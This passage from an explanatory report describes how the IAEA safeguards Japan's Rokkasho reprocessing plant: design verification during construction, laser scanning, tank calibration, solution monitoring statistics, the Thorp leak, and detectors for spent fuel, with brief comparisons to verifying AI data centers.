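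None of this makes the advice bad. The IAEA could hardly have designed a workable system without the operators, who knew how these plants behaved. Several recommendations also burdened operators, such as early disclosure of designs and access to their accounting systems. But the forum is better evidence of how to safeguard a large plant than of whether the resulting safeguards are good enough. A similar forum on AI data centers would face the same difficulty, since many of the people who know most about running them work for the companies that own them.

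The recommendations also burdened member states unequally. Safeguards were voluntary for France, Britain and the United States, and Germany canceled its planned 500-tonne plant. Japan was therefore the only member state required to accept full IAEA safeguards at a large plant.

### From advice to a working system

The IAEA set up a JNFL Project Office in 1991, a year before the forum finished. The office's job was to have an effective and affordable safeguards system ready as the plant was built and tested. In its early years, the office chose measuring and monitoring systems and worked out a systematic way to check the plant's design. Later it refined the overall approach, wrote procedures and developed a computer system to combine the inspectors' data.

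By the final stage, the team had about 35 members. They included staff from several IAEA departments and its laboratory, as well as consultants, contractors, interns and cost-free experts, whom other organizations lend to the IAEA without charge. The cost-free experts came from the same five countries that had taken part in LASCAR. JNFL also provided one to work with the team in Vienna, which made communication with Japan faster and clearer.

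The IAEA, the Japanese government and JNFL shared the cost. Johnson estimates that the government paid about 60 percent, including for instruments and their installation. The IAEA would have struggled to build anything on this scale without that money, but the arrangement made the country under inspection the project's main funder.

Five people headed the project between 1991 and 2006. Ehinger and Johnson describe staff turnover as a continuing problem for the IAEA, because a government and an operator may negotiate with it for many years while its staff keeps changing.

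JNFL gave the IAEA preliminary design information very early, as LASCAR had recommended, but this helped less than it should have. JNFL's contracts made the French design very difficult to change (Johnson describes it as "pretty much cast in stone"), and the IAEA couldn't yet say what it needed. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) concludes that the forum had some influence on the plant but much more on the safeguards approach. The project team did recognize that some instruments, such as those that measure volume and flow during operation, had to be installed during construction.

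JNFL explains in its 2006 paper that it proposed several layers of checks to make up for the limits of accountancy. It modeled them on the way nuclear plants use multiple safety systems in case one fails. The checks included new ways to confirm how the plant was handling solutions and powder. Staff of British, French and Japanese operators took the same view in *Safeguarding of large scale reprocessing and MOX plants* (1997), which assigns an important role to process monitoring and to evidence that isn't a measurement of plutonium.

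According to MEXT, the system cut the inspection workload to nearly a third of what it would have been if inspectors had repeated their Tokai routine at Rokkasho.

Ehinger and Johnson write that some of the safeguards measures were also more expensive and technically demanding than the forum's members had expected. LASCAR had recommended shared instruments partly to save money, but ensuring that each party could trust them was difficult and expensive. The on-site laboratory added substantial building and running costs. The forum had also called for computerized data collection, but the IAEA started work on its data system much too late, which led to costly changes in the format of JNFL's declarations and the procedures for transmitting data.

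## Checking the plant against its drawings during construction

Cameras and seals on Rokkasho's declared exits would be of little use if the plant also had undeclared exits. A narrow pipe branching off behind a tank could carry plutonium solution to a room missing from the drawings, bypassing the instruments meant to measure it. To rule this out, inspectors carry out design information verification, which means checking that the operator has built the plant as its declared drawings show and that the plant continues to match them.

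Much of this work was possible only during construction. The most important tanks and pipes stand in concrete cells, which JNFL closed permanently before operation. A cell is too radioactive to enter once dissolved fuel has run through it. JNFL began testing with real spent fuel in March 2006, according to its 2006 paper. Since then, inspectors have had to rely largely on earlier measurements, photographs and seals for these cells.

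### From the questionnaire to the closed cell

The process starts with a design information questionnaire, which the operator fills in and the government sends to the IAEA. The questionnaire describes the plant's purpose and capacity, its layout, the path of the nuclear material, the features that matter for safeguards, and the accounting procedures. In 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors called on states to provide preliminary information as soon as they decide to build a facility (Durst, Metcalf and colleagues, 2009, *Report of the Workshop on Nuclear Facility Design Information Examination and Verification*). JNFL submitted a preliminary questionnaire for Rokkasho's fuel storage area that year and one for the main plant in 1993.

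Inspectors then examined the drawings at JNFL's office in Tokyo. They checked whether the design was consistent with the plant's declared function and capacity. They also looked for routes someone could use to remove plutonium, and for places to put cameras and seals. The IAEA uses such drawings to compile a list of essential equipment, the items that determine what a plant can do and how much material it can hold.

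Inspectors at the construction site began by checking the depth of the excavations. Many of the process buildings have up to four basement levels, and an undeclared room would be easiest to add before the concrete was poured. Inspectors visited about every three months at first, then monthly once contractors were installing pipes and vessels. Until 2002 they used tape measures, rulers, handheld laser distance meters, Polaroid cameras and sketch pads.

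Sources differ on when construction began. The workshop report by Durst and colleagues gives 1996. JNFL gives April 1993, four months after it received its license, and World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho reprocessing plant completion delayed again* and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International also give 1993. That year is almost certainly right, because JNFL is the best source on its own building work.

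It is harder to tell when verification began. JNFL writes that design checks took place in practice from the beginning of construction. But the IAEA did not hold its first trial verification of the main plant until September 1999, and regular verifications began in February 2000 with the building where machines shear and dissolve the fuel. By October 2006, inspectors had completed 58 of these verifications, or about one every six weeks. Most likely, inspectors made early checks from 1993, regular site visits from about 1996, and formal verifications of the main plant from 2000.

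Inspectors traced the critical pipes inside the cells along their whole length and documented the routes. According to the IAEA's 2019 design guide, inspectors visiting a construction site may also identify pipes and openings that pass through containment walls. The IAEA supports their observations with photographs, including some taken as contractors pour the concrete for foundations, walls and ceilings.

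Ehinger and Johnson write that inspectors could not fully verify every relevant feature, so the IAEA ranked the features by importance. Inspectors checked every feature in the top group but only a small random selection in the lowest group.

Random checks are much more likely to expose a scheme that needs many alterations than one that needs only a few. Suppose inspectors check a random tenth of the minor features. If an operator has secretly altered one of them, the chance of finding it is 10 percent. If a hidden production line requires 20 alterations, the chance of finding at least one is about 88 percent. Random sampling is a reasonable way to look for a hidden production line, but it gives little protection where a single extra pipe would be enough, so those places belong in the group that inspectors check completely.

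Somebody could still change the equipment after a check but before the cell closed, so inspectors verified the equipment again in a random selection of cells just before closure. They can also seal the entrance to a cell after checking it. If engineers later need to go back in, the IAEA's guide suggests that an inspector watch the work and then restore the seals.

Even so, Ehinger and Johnson concede that the great efforts to maintain continuity of knowledge didn't always succeed, and in a later paper they call this the biggest challenge of the exercise.

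 Because the final checks were random, some cells with a gap in their record may have closed without another look.

Verification continues for as long as the plant exists. Inspectors repeat it at least once a year, usually during the annual stocktaking, but cover only part of the plan each time. They also return when the operator changes something relevant. This still matters at Rokkasho because JNFL's February 2026 progress chart includes work to connect new equipment to the existing plant.

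For closed cells, inspectors depend mostly on indirect evidence. They could in theory re-enter some areas to check the traced pipes, but only with great difficulty. Otherwise, they can check how the plant behaves. For example, if all the liquid that leaves one tank arrives in the next, no hidden branch has drawn any off. *Use of process monitoring for verifying facility design of large-scale reprocessing plants* describes work in the 1990s by an American program supporting the IAEA on ways to verify a design with data from trials that use no spent fuel. JNFL also lists maintaining earlier design checks among the uses of Rokkasho's continuous tank monitoring.

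### The laser scanner

Tape measures and sketches were adequate for walls and basements, but much less so for cells packed with pipes. At the request of the IAEA's JNFL Project Office, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, adapted a commercial surveying laser scanner for the job. The scanner sweeps an infrared beam in all directions and measures the distance to each surface from the reflected light. It typically takes less than five minutes to produce a three-dimensional image accurate to about a millimeter. Its range was 50 meters at first and later 80.

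Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, describe how inspectors use it to find changes:

1. They scan a room from several positions, because the beam can't pass through solid objects, and combine the scans into a reference model.
2. They compare the model with the operator's drawings, measuring pipes and vessels on the screen.
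3. On a later visit, they scan the room again. Software calculates how far each surface in the new scan lies from the reference model and colors the differences red if they exceed a threshold that the inspector has chosen.
4. They investigate whatever is red.

The second scan doesn't have to come from the same position or even the same type of scanner. Durst and colleagues say the smallest change the software highlights is a centimeter or less.

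According to the workshop report, the scanner first reached Rokkasho in about 2002 and soon became invaluable, but using it took more work than expected. Construction went on around the clock, and scaffolding and tarpaulins often blocked the view. Combining the scans of a complicated cell took a long time, and inspectors struggled to interpret the images if they hadn't noted where the scanner stood. They also had to compare the first model with the drawings by eye, and many had no training in reading engineering drawings.

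By 2009 the IAEA had only three scanners, one of them permanently at Rokkasho. About 40 of its 250 inspectors had learned to use them, and roughly 10 of those 40 had since left. A newer model cost $150,000 to $200,000, which is very little compared with the cost of the plant.

A more fundamental problem is that the scanner is least usable where inspectors need it most. Its main advantage is that it can compare a room before and after, but in 2010 Johnson and Ehinger still listed a version that could go back into contaminated areas as a pending need. In the most radioactive cells, the scans could therefore reveal changes made before closure, but not afterward. (Radiation wouldn't keep inspectors out of a finished AI data center.)

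The scanner also can't capture the insides of vessels or anything behind concrete. Inspectors examined the insides of vessels with cameras and sketch pads. For pipes hidden in walls or floors, the IAEA had ground-penetrating radar, which sends radio pulses into a material and records the reflections. Jung and colleagues report that it reaches up to 15 meters in dry concrete. But the workshop participants found the IAEA's radar images hard to interpret and still considered detecting concealed pipes an unmet need.

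Laser scanning has since spread to other sites. In *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification*, Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues (2025) describe its use since 2014 at Onkalo, Finland's underground repository for spent fuel. Inspectors scan each new section of tunnel with a high-precision stationary scanner, add it to the reference model, and later use mobile scanners to look for changes. This suits a tunnel that people can still enter, but it doesn't solve the problem of Rokkasho's closed cells.

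### Calibrating the tanks

Inspectors can still get the wrong plutonium figure for a tank that matches its drawings. The tank's instruments show the height of the liquid, and inspectors need to know the volume at each height. Nobody can calculate this precisely enough from the drawings, because real tanks vary slightly in shape and contain pipes and other fittings. The operator therefore adds known amounts of liquid step by step and records the instrument reading after each addition.

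Because calibration errors are systematic, even small ones matter. At full capacity, a 0.1 percent error in the input accountancy tank would put the yearly figure off by 8 kg, which is one significant quantity.

JNFL had to calibrate hundreds of vessels. The IAEA reviewed their designs and judged just under 100 of them relevant to safeguards. Ehinger and Johnson describe three levels of involvement:

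| Importance of the vessel | What the IAEA did |
|---|---|
| Lower | Used JNFL's calibration data to work out its own equations |
| Higher | Witnessed at least one calibration run and recorded the data independently |
| Highest | Fully inspected three calibration runs |

At the lowest level, the IAEA could catch a mistake in JNFL's arithmetic, but it would have used any false readings in its own equations. That level of checking sensibly saves effort on minor vessels. Three witnessed runs give much better protection, because inspectors see the liquid go in and can check that the results repeat.

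Calibrating the tanks was slow and took many people. In many cases, the team set up measuring vessels of known volume inside the cell and added the liquid directly to the tank. Now that the cells are closed, staff must add the liquid from accessible corridors, through pipes that the team may not have used the first time. If a new calibration differs from the original, the tank may have changed, or the different route may have affected the measurement. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that future plants install permanent calibration equipment from the start, so that staff can repeat the procedure under the same conditions.

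### The flaw in the input tank

The input accountancy tank got more attention than any other vessel. Before building and installing it, the Japanese side made an exact copy at a demonstration facility to study how the tank worked and how well they could measure its contents.

The installed tank nevertheless had a major flaw. Its gauges measure the depth of the liquid from the pressure of air bubbling out of vertical tubes. The designers had put sheaths around these tubes to keep them steady while the plant mixed the liquid. Cold commissioning, the trials before any spent fuel entered the plant, showed that air was collecting under the sheaths and making the pressure readings wrong. The IAEA asked for a modification, and JNFL had to cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money.

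Ehinger and Johnson don't explain why the copy failed to expose the problem. In their later paper, they still strongly encourage operators to build such copies, but they want the IAEA and the national authorities to take an active part in verifying the test results.

Comparing the tank with its drawings wouldn't have revealed the fault, because the fault was in the design. Somebody had to run the tank and notice that the readings made no sense. It was also lucky that the flaw was found before spent fuel had passed through the tank, because after that workers could no longer have gone in and cut the sheaths off.

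### Keeping the drawings under joint seal

Inspectors needed detailed drawings that JNFL had good reasons to keep secret. Some contained trade secrets, and some could have helped another country build a plant to separate plutonium. Inspectors were therefore allowed to study the drawings but not take them away.

In Tokyo, JNFL kept the drawings and process diagrams on a secured computer inside a protective enclosure, which both the IAEA and the Japanese authorities sealed. At the plant, paper drawings went into locked cabinets in the inspectors' office, also under joint seal, so neither side could open the enclosure or the cabinets alone. This protected JNFL's secrets and also the IAEA, because nobody could quietly replace a drawing with one that matched an altered pipe.

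For the most sensitive features, inspectors could often avoid looking at the design directly by watching how the equipment performed during testing or by verifying the equipment around it. This is less intrusive but less conclusive. Ehinger and Johnson advise keeping such sensitive design information to a minimum.

The laser scanner made secrecy harder to maintain because its images were almost as detailed as photographs. JNFL and the Japanese authorities watched carefully to make sure no inspector took a hard disk of scans back to Vienna. Inspectors therefore had to do all the analysis at the plant, where specialists at headquarters couldn't easily help them. The workshop report describes control of these data as a possible obstacle to using the scanner more widely.

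### Why early information changed so little

JNFL's early disclosure did little to make the plant easier to inspect, partly because much of the design already existed. *The Status of Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, 1989) reports that basic design began in February 1987 and detailed design had started by 1989. The LASCAR forum first met 20 months after basic design began, and the IAEA did not open its project office until 1991.

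By then, changes to the design also meant changes to JNFL's contracts. The plant was based on the French company Cogema's technology and modeled on its plants at La Hague. But according to Nuclear Engineering International, engineers extensively reworked the design for Japanese conditions, including earthquakes, and added some Japanese and British technology. So the French design could change when a requirement was firm and came early enough, but the safeguards requirements weren't firm and came too late.

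More flexible contracts alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the IAEA had no detailed list of changes to request. It hadn't yet decided how it would safeguard the plant. Working groups began studying the approach for each area of the main plant only after JNFL submitted the questionnaire in 1993, the year construction started. Ehinger and Johnson consider this somewhat expected for a new kind of plant, and they recommend earlier and more intense discussions about the safeguards approach.

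The design did include some general requirements. JNFL credits the LASCAR discussions with securing space for the inspectors' laboratory and for radiation detectors. Reserving a room or a stretch of wall for equipment that the IAEA would choose later was much easier than redesigning a tank or a sampling system.

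## Following liquid through the tanks

Nobody can look into most of Rokkasho's process tanks because the cells around them are now closed. Inspectors can use pressure gauges outside the cells to work out how much liquid a tank holds and when the liquid moves, a method called solution monitoring. Inspectors at Karlsruhe had attempted this by copying chart recordings by hand. In *Development and Installation of Solution Measurement and Monitoring System (SMMS) at TRP*, Satoh, Yamanaka and colleagues describe an electronic system at Tokai that monitored ten vessels from 1999. Rokkasho's system monitors 92 vessels.

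### Measuring liquid with air bubbles

The tanks contain open-ended metal tubes, called dip tubes, that reach down from the top. Compressed air flows slowly through each tube and bubbles out at the tip. The gauge is at the other end of the air line, in a room where people can work, because an electronic gauge inside the tank would sit in hot, radioactive acid and nobody could get in to repair it.

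To push out a bubble, the air must overcome the weight of the liquid above the tip. The pressure in the tube therefore equals the pressure of that liquid plus the pressure of the air at the top of the tank. A tank needs three tubes. A long one ends near the bottom, a medium one ends a known distance *s* higher up, and a short one ends above the liquid, where it measures only the air pressure.

The long tube has *s* more liquid above its tip than the medium one. The pressure difference between the two, ΔP, gives the density of the liquid, ρ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity:

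ρ = ΔP / (g · s)

The pressure difference between the long and short tubes comes from the whole depth of liquid above the long tube's tip. Dividing the difference by ρ · g gives that depth.

If the tips of the long and medium tubes are 0.2 meters apart and their pressures differ by 2,943 pascals, the liquid's density is 2,943 / (9.81 × 0.2) = 1,500 kg per cubic meter, one and a half times that of water. At that density, a pressure difference of 17,658 pascals between the long and short tubes means the liquid is 1.2 meters deep. The calibration curve that inspectors and JNFL established during construction then converts the depth into a volume.

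*Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) describes more than 15 years of experience with such a system at Tokai, in a facility that turns plutonium solution into powder. The tank holds about 300 liters at a depth of 1.2 meters, and each tube releases roughly one bubble a second. During calibration with water, the pressure difference used to calculate density was about 2,000 pascals. To know the volume to within 0.1 or 0.2 percent, the operator had to measure that difference to within 2 pascals, the pressure exerted by 0.2 millimeters of water.

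At that precision, several small effects matter:

| Effect | Typical size at Tokai |
|---|---|
| The solution expands or shrinks between the tank and the laboratory (6°C difference) | 0.42% |
| The air in the tubing has weight (gauge 11 meters above the tank) | 0.13% |
| The tank has expanded since its calibration (16°C warmer) | 0.08% |
| Bubbles disturb the pressure as they form at the tip | 0.05% |
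| Air loses pressure as it flows through the tube | 0.001% |

The operator corrected for the first two from the start. The next two partly canceled each other, and the last was too small to need correction. Hosoma found that the volume measurements had a systematic uncertainty below 0.1 percent and a random uncertainty below 0.15 percent, half the international target values of the time. Six tonnes of plutonium had passed through the tank by then, so this is good evidence that the method holds up in routine use.

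### Two levels of monitoring

Rokkasho has two versions of the system. In the 12 most important vessels, the IAEA has its own high-accuracy gauges, connected directly to the lines from JNFL's dip tubes. According to Ehinger and Johnson, these gauges achieved a volume uncertainty of ±0.05 percent during commissioning, or ±2.5 liters in a tank holding 5 cubic meters. This is better than the long-term result at Tokai, so the gauges may do a little worse after years of use.

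The IAEA has its own gauges but still depends on the plant's tubes and air supply. If somebody changed the airflow, or a tube became partly blocked, even an accurate gauge would give the wrong depth. The input and output accountancy tanks matter most to the plutonium balance, so they have extra instruments that check the airflow.

For the other 80 vessels, inspectors rely on JNFL's own sensors, most of them ordinary industrial pressure gauges. The system splits each sensor's electrical signal, sending one copy to JNFL's control system and the other to an inspectors' cabinet. Each process building has one of these cabinets, which sends the data to the inspectors' central computer. Some of the signals come from temperature sensors, and others from neutron detectors on the solvent extraction equipment, where liquid depth isn't very informative.

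Splitting the signal saves the IAEA from installing 80 more sets of gauges, but the IAEA must then trust measurements that start in the operator's equipment. But as at Karlsruhe, the operator would have to falsify several records consistently to hide a removal. At Rokkasho, those records would eventually have to match the readings from one of the 12 vessels with IAEA gauges, because the tanks are connected.

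### Turning pressure readings into alarms

Inspectors can't read continuous records from 92 vessels by eye. They use a program called Solution Monitoring Software, which processes the data in several steps:

1. It finds the moments when the level in a vessel starts or stops changing, and uses them to divide the record into events, such as filling, waiting and emptying.
2. It compares each event with a reference pattern, meaning the way that vessel normally behaves. If a tank that usually empties in 40 minutes takes two hours, the difference can trigger an alarm.
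3. It calculates how much liquid left the sending vessel and how much reached the receiving one.
4. If the two volumes don't match closely enough, it raises an alarm, and an inspector examines the record.

The reference pattern also covers operations other than transfers. Hosoma shows a record from Tokai in which the operator stops stirring a tank, measures the volume twice, circulates the liquid, takes a sample and starts stirring again. Each step is visible in the record, so an inspector can check that the operator circulated the liquid before sampling it. This matters because a sample from a badly mixed tank could contain too little plutonium.

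Inspectors can also compare the recorded tank levels with what the operator said would happen, which JAEA (2009) describes as an important role of solution monitoring. If JNFL declares that a tank stood idle overnight but the record shows that its level dropped at 3 a.m., the drop has to be explained.

All this works best when the operator follows standard procedures that software can recognize, which is one of the lessons Ehinger and Johnson draw from Tokai. It also works best when a tank fills, rests and then empties, because inspectors can measure the level while no liquid is entering or leaving. Some tanks drain continuously, even while filling. If such a tank drains at 3 cubic meters an hour, a one-minute error in marking the end of a delivery changes the calculated volume by 50 liters.

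### When 100 liters go missing

Suppose 5.00 cubic meters of solution leave one tank and 4.90 arrive in the next. The missing 100 liters are 2 percent of the batch. If both tanks have gauges accurate to 0.05 percent, the combined measurement error is about 3.5 liters, so properly working gauges are very unlikely to account for the difference.

There are several innocent explanations:

- The liquid may have cooled. The plutonium solution at Tokai shrinks by about 0.07 percent for each degree. If this solution behaves similarly, cooling by 10°C would account for 35 liters.
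- Some water may have evaporated. At Tokai, evaporation shows up as a slight downward trend even in a tank that nobody is using.
- Some of the liquid may still be in the pipe or pump between the tanks, to be pushed out by the next batch.
- The calibration may have drifted, or a tube may be partly blocked. A blockage raises the pressure needed to push air through the tube, so the tank looks fuller than it is.

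Mass helps to separate these explanations. The dip tubes provide both volume and density, and multiplying the two gives the mass of the solution. Hosoma found that mass was almost unaffected by stirring and temperature, both of which disturbed the volume reading. In the example, suppose the solution had a density of 1.400 kg per liter when it left the first tank, so that the batch weighed 7,000 kg. Depending on the cause, inspectors would see roughly the following in the second tank:

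| Sole cause of the missing 100 liters | Density on arrival | Mass on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 1.429 kg per liter | 7,000 kg |
| Evaporation of water | 1.408 kg per liter | 6,900 kg |
| Solution left in the pipe | 1.400 kg per liter | 6,860 kg |
| Solution removed by somebody | 1.400 kg per liter | 6,860 kg |

The last two rows are identical, so inspectors can't tell theft from liquid left in a pipe by looking at a single transfer. They have to check later batches, because liquid left in a pipe normally arrives with one of them and makes it look too large, while stolen liquid never arrives.

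The missing 100 liters would be more serious at the end of the process than at the start, where the plutonium is very dilute. The leak at Thorp in Britain shows roughly how much plutonium freshly dissolved fuel contains. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* reports that the 83,000 liters that escaped contained 160 kg of plutonium, or about 1.9 grams per liter. Lyman's figure of 190 kg would make it about 2.3 grams. Rokkasho's input solution may be somewhat richer, because about 1 percent of the fuel it was designed for is plutonium, compared with about 0.7 percent of the heavy metal in the Thorp leak. At the other end of the process, the Tokai facility normally received 55 kg of plutonium per batch in its 300-liter tank, or about 180 grams per liter.

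| | Dissolved fuel | Plutonium product |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium per liter | 1.9 g | 180 g |
| Plutonium in 100 liters | 0.19 kg | 18 kg |
| Volume containing 8 kg | about 4,200 liters | about 44 liters |

The missing 100 liters would contain about one-fortieth of a significant quantity of plutonium if they were dissolved fuel, and more than two significant quantities if they were concentrated product. Losing that much product in one transfer would be hard to overlook because it would be a third of a Tokai batch. A 2 percent shortfall in the same batch would be only 6 liters but would still contain more than a kilogram of plutonium.

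### How much the tank data improve detection

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to calculate the benefit while Rokkasho was under construction. *Solution monitoring* (1997) used simulated data from the plant, first for a system of three tanks and then for a more realistic one of 15. The study ran four tests. Two checked whether a waiting tank had lost volume or mass, since only measurement error should change its readings. The other two checked whether volume or mass had gone missing during a transfer.

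The study describes a way to correct for systematic errors, which cause most of the uncertainty in a yearly plutonium balance. If one tank's gauge reads 0.3 percent higher than the next one's, the volumes will disagree by about 0.3 percent in every transfer. Inspectors can estimate this disagreement by averaging it over, for example, 20 transfers, and then subtract it from later results.

The benefit depends heavily on how much the transfers vary for other reasons. Suppose Rokkasho moves 8,000 kg of plutonium a year between two tanks in batches of 55 kg, which requires about 145 transfers, and inspectors use 20 transfers to estimate the correction. If they know the plutonium concentration exactly, the results for the year are as follows:

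| Random variation in each transfer | Error left in the correction | Standard deviation for the year | Loss detectable with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22% | 19 kg | 63 kg |
| 0.2% | 0.045% | 3.8 kg | 13 kg |

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction, because any error in it affects every later transfer. Liquid that stays in pipes adds to the random variation, and according to the Los Alamos study, large variations of this kind would make the technique less effective. The technique should still bring some improvement in detecting slow losses and a definite improvement in detecting sudden ones.

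Sudden losses are easier to detect in the same example. A random variation of 1 percent gives each batch a standard deviation of 0.55 kg. Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of noticing the removal of 1.8 kg from a single batch if they accepted a 5 percent false alarm rate. In the earlier example, a loss had to reach 13 to 23 kg for inspectors to detect it with the ten-day plutonium balance.

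The correction has two weaknesses. First, it requires 20 transfers from which inspectors know nothing was stolen. If a state had been taking the same small percentage from the beginning, the correction would subtract the theft as if it were gauge error. Commissioning trials with water or uranium could provide these transfers, because there is no plutonium to steal, although the gauges may behave a little differently with another liquid. Second, the comparison can't reveal an error that two tanks share. If both gauges read 0.3 percent high, the volumes will match even though both are wrong.

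*Enhanced safeguards via solution monitoring*, another Los Alamos report, estimated that under certain assumptions, tank data would reduce the standard deviation of the whole annual plutonium balance from about 17 kg to about 4 kg. By the method used earlier, that would cut the loss detectable with 95 percent probability from about 56 kg to about 13 kg, still above the 8 kg goal. The report cautions that such a reduction won't always be possible. Its starting point of 17 kg is also much lower than the 80 kg that follows from a 1 percent uncertainty at Rokkasho.

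The report also identifies a more dependable benefit. Any calculation of how large a loss must be to stand out depends on assumptions about measurement error, and inspectors can check those assumptions against continuous data from the tanks.

In *Solution Monitoring*, Burr, Coulter and colleagues (2003) discussed the statistical and practical benefits of solution monitoring. They expected it to be challenging but extremely useful alongside accountancy, cameras and seals. JAEA later studied whether it could replace some of the frequent plutonium balances, which it only supplements at Rokkasho.

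### Volume is not plutonium

The tank readings don't directly show how much plutonium the liquid contains. Suppose a batch of 5,000 liters of dissolved fuel contains 1.9 grams of plutonium per liter and JNFL declares 1.8. JNFL would have hidden half a kilogram, even though every level, volume and transfer matched its declaration. After 16 such batches, the hidden plutonium would amount to a significant quantity.

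Density is a weak check for missing plutonium. Dissolved fuel contains so much more uranium than plutonium that removing all the plutonium would change the density by only a few thousandths of a gram per cubic centimeter. At Tokai, the dip tube and laboratory measurements of density typically differed by up to 0.002 grams per cubic centimeter when nothing was wrong, so a change of that size could pass for ordinary measurement error.

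Density is more useful for the concentrated product, where plutonium makes up much of the solution's weight. If somebody removed some product and replaced it with dilute acid, the density would fall noticeably. But they could instead replace it with uranium solution, which a reprocessing plant has plenty of, at a concentration that matches the original density. Inspectors would then measure the correct volume, density and mass even though plutonium was missing.

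Only measuring the concentration would expose this, so inspectors also take samples for laboratory analysis. Durst and colleagues say that reprocessing plants can't be monitored remotely without instruments that measure plutonium in the process solutions as they flow. The tank data are still useful between samples, because if the level and density of a sampled tank haven't changed, inspectors have good reason to think the earlier analysis still applies.

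### The leak at Thorp

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. At Thorp, staff had evidence of a leak for months before they found it.

The broken pipe fed a suspended accountancy tank, which swayed when staff agitated its contents. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed*, the swaying most likely cracked the pipe through metal fatigue. The designers hadn't fully allowed for the movement, and the effect on the pipes wasn't adequately considered when operations changed around 1997.

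The pipe was leaking by about August 2004. In January 2005 it broke completely and the leak sped up, as World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence* recounts. After accountancy calculations pointed to a loss in April, staff sent a camera into the cell and found the liquid on April 20. By then, according to Engineering X, the leaked liquid amounted to three and a half times the capacity of its intended tank.

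The volume of liquid was more than 800 times the shortfall in the worked example. A routine comparison of volumes sent and received should have revealed it easily, if someone was measuring the volume upstream of the break.

According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operator's board of inquiry found that the plant shut down more than a month after the first clear signs of trouble. The board thought staff might have recognized the problem about seven months earlier if they had questioned abnormal results and followed the sampling procedures. The US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005), a safety bulletin for its own sites, reports that the operators made the leak worse by failing to monitor process indicators. The British regulator also blamed poor maintenance of the leak detection equipment.

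The board found that Thorp had a "new plant" culture in which people didn't expect it to leak, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. That would explain why nobody looked, though the plant had been running for 11 years by then. A court later fined the operator £500,000, and the regulator's report listed 55 recommendations and actions.

Rokkasho has some protection against this kind of failure. The tank data go to IAEA and Japanese inspectors as well as to JNFL, and the inspectors have no production targets. An alarm would go unanswered only if several organizations ignored it. But inspectors can also get used to false alarms.

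Suppose each of the 92 vessels has two events a day and the software tests each event once. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, inspectors would have to investigate about nine false alarms a day, and they would soon learn to expect an innocent explanation for each alarm. At a rate of one in 1,000, they would have a false alarm about every five days, which is manageable. But to get that rate, they would have to raise the alarm threshold from 1.645 to about 3.1 standard deviations, and a loss would then have to be 44 percent larger for them to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

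### How well the software has worked

In June 2007, more than a year after JNFL began testing the plant with spent fuel, the automatic analysis wasn't fully working. Durst and colleagues reported that the monitoring system functioned, but inspectors still had to process and evaluate much of the data by hand. They described many of Rokkasho's safeguards systems as prototypes and expected them to improve with experience, as Tokai's had.

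By the end of 2009, Ehinger and Johnson were describing the software as highly developed and routinely used by inspectors at the plant, with automatic event detection and alarms. Ehinger also co-wrote the 2007 report, so the more favorable description probably reflects real progress. However, Ehinger and Johnson gave no figures for how many alarms were false or how many unusual events the software missed.

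The IAEA later replaced part of the equipment. *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System* (Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues, 2014) presents new data collection hardware and software for the 12 vessels with IAEA gauges. The upgrade added backup components to make the system more reliable. It also let inspectors calibrate the gauges in place with portable equipment, which addresses one of the innocent causes of a mismatch. Plenteda, Alessandrello and their colleagues, all from the IAEA, call the tank monitoring one of the most important and complex of the plant's unattended systems.

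JNFL has processed spent fuel at Rokkasho only in tests, so inspectors haven't yet used the system through a full year of commercial operation.

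## Detectors and cameras for fuel, powder and waste

Inspectors can track plutonium with pressure gauges only while it is dissolved. The plutonium enters Rokkasho inside fuel assemblies and leaves mostly as powder, with a little in solid waste. Inspectors check these solids with radiation detectors, scales and cameras, most of which run unattended.

The detectors respond to two main kinds of radiation, gamma rays and neutrons. Almost anything that has spent time in a reactor emits gamma rays, but neutrons come mainly from heavy elements such as plutonium and curium, so they are better evidence that fuel is present.

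### Spent fuel

Fuel can arrive too fast for inspectors to watch every delivery. Yokota, Ishikawa and colleagues (1998) expected up to 1,000 assemblies in 90 days. Their paper, *Integrated Monitoring and Reviewing Systems for the Rokkasho Spent Fuel Receipt*, describes an unattended system that NMCC and Los Alamos developed with the IAEA, JNFL and the Japanese government.

A transport cask goes into one of two underwater unloading pits. A machine lifts out the assemblies one at a time and moves each through a narrow canal to the pond. Each canal has four detector units, two on each side, and each unit has a neutron detector and a gamma detector.

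If both signals rise, spent fuel is passing. If only the gamma signal rises, the object is probably other reactor hardware, such as the metal boxes that surround some assemblies. The order of the peaks shows the direction of travel, because an assembly entering the plant passes the detectors nearest the unloading pit first. Software then compares the time and direction with JNFL's declaration.

One underwater camera in each canal films the detector tubes as well as the fuel, because somebody could try to block the radiation by putting shielding around the detectors. When radiation rises, the camera's recorder speeds up from one frame every three minutes to five frames per second. The designers limited how long the faster recording could last, so that a faulty detector couldn't use up all the tape. The other four underwater cameras film the unloading pits. The 12 cameras above the water have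 overlapping views from opposite sides, which makes it harder to hide something behind a crane.

The system checks every assembly for gross defects, but a few missing rods could go undetected because the remaining rods would still produce both signals.

Each assembly goes from the pond to a feeding cell, where a crane tips it onto its side before it enters the shears. Ehinger and Johnson describe four instruments that reach through the cell walls on the two fuel lines. Each instrument combines a camera with neutron and gamma detectors. A separate radiation-resistant camera on each line films the shearing machine.

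Inspectors also want to read the assembly's identification number before the shears destroy it. They can use two cameras on each line for this, but the cameras belong to JNFL and their images aren't authenticated. A false image could give inspectors the wrong number, although the radiation detectors should still show that an assembly had passed.

### Estimating plutonium from curium

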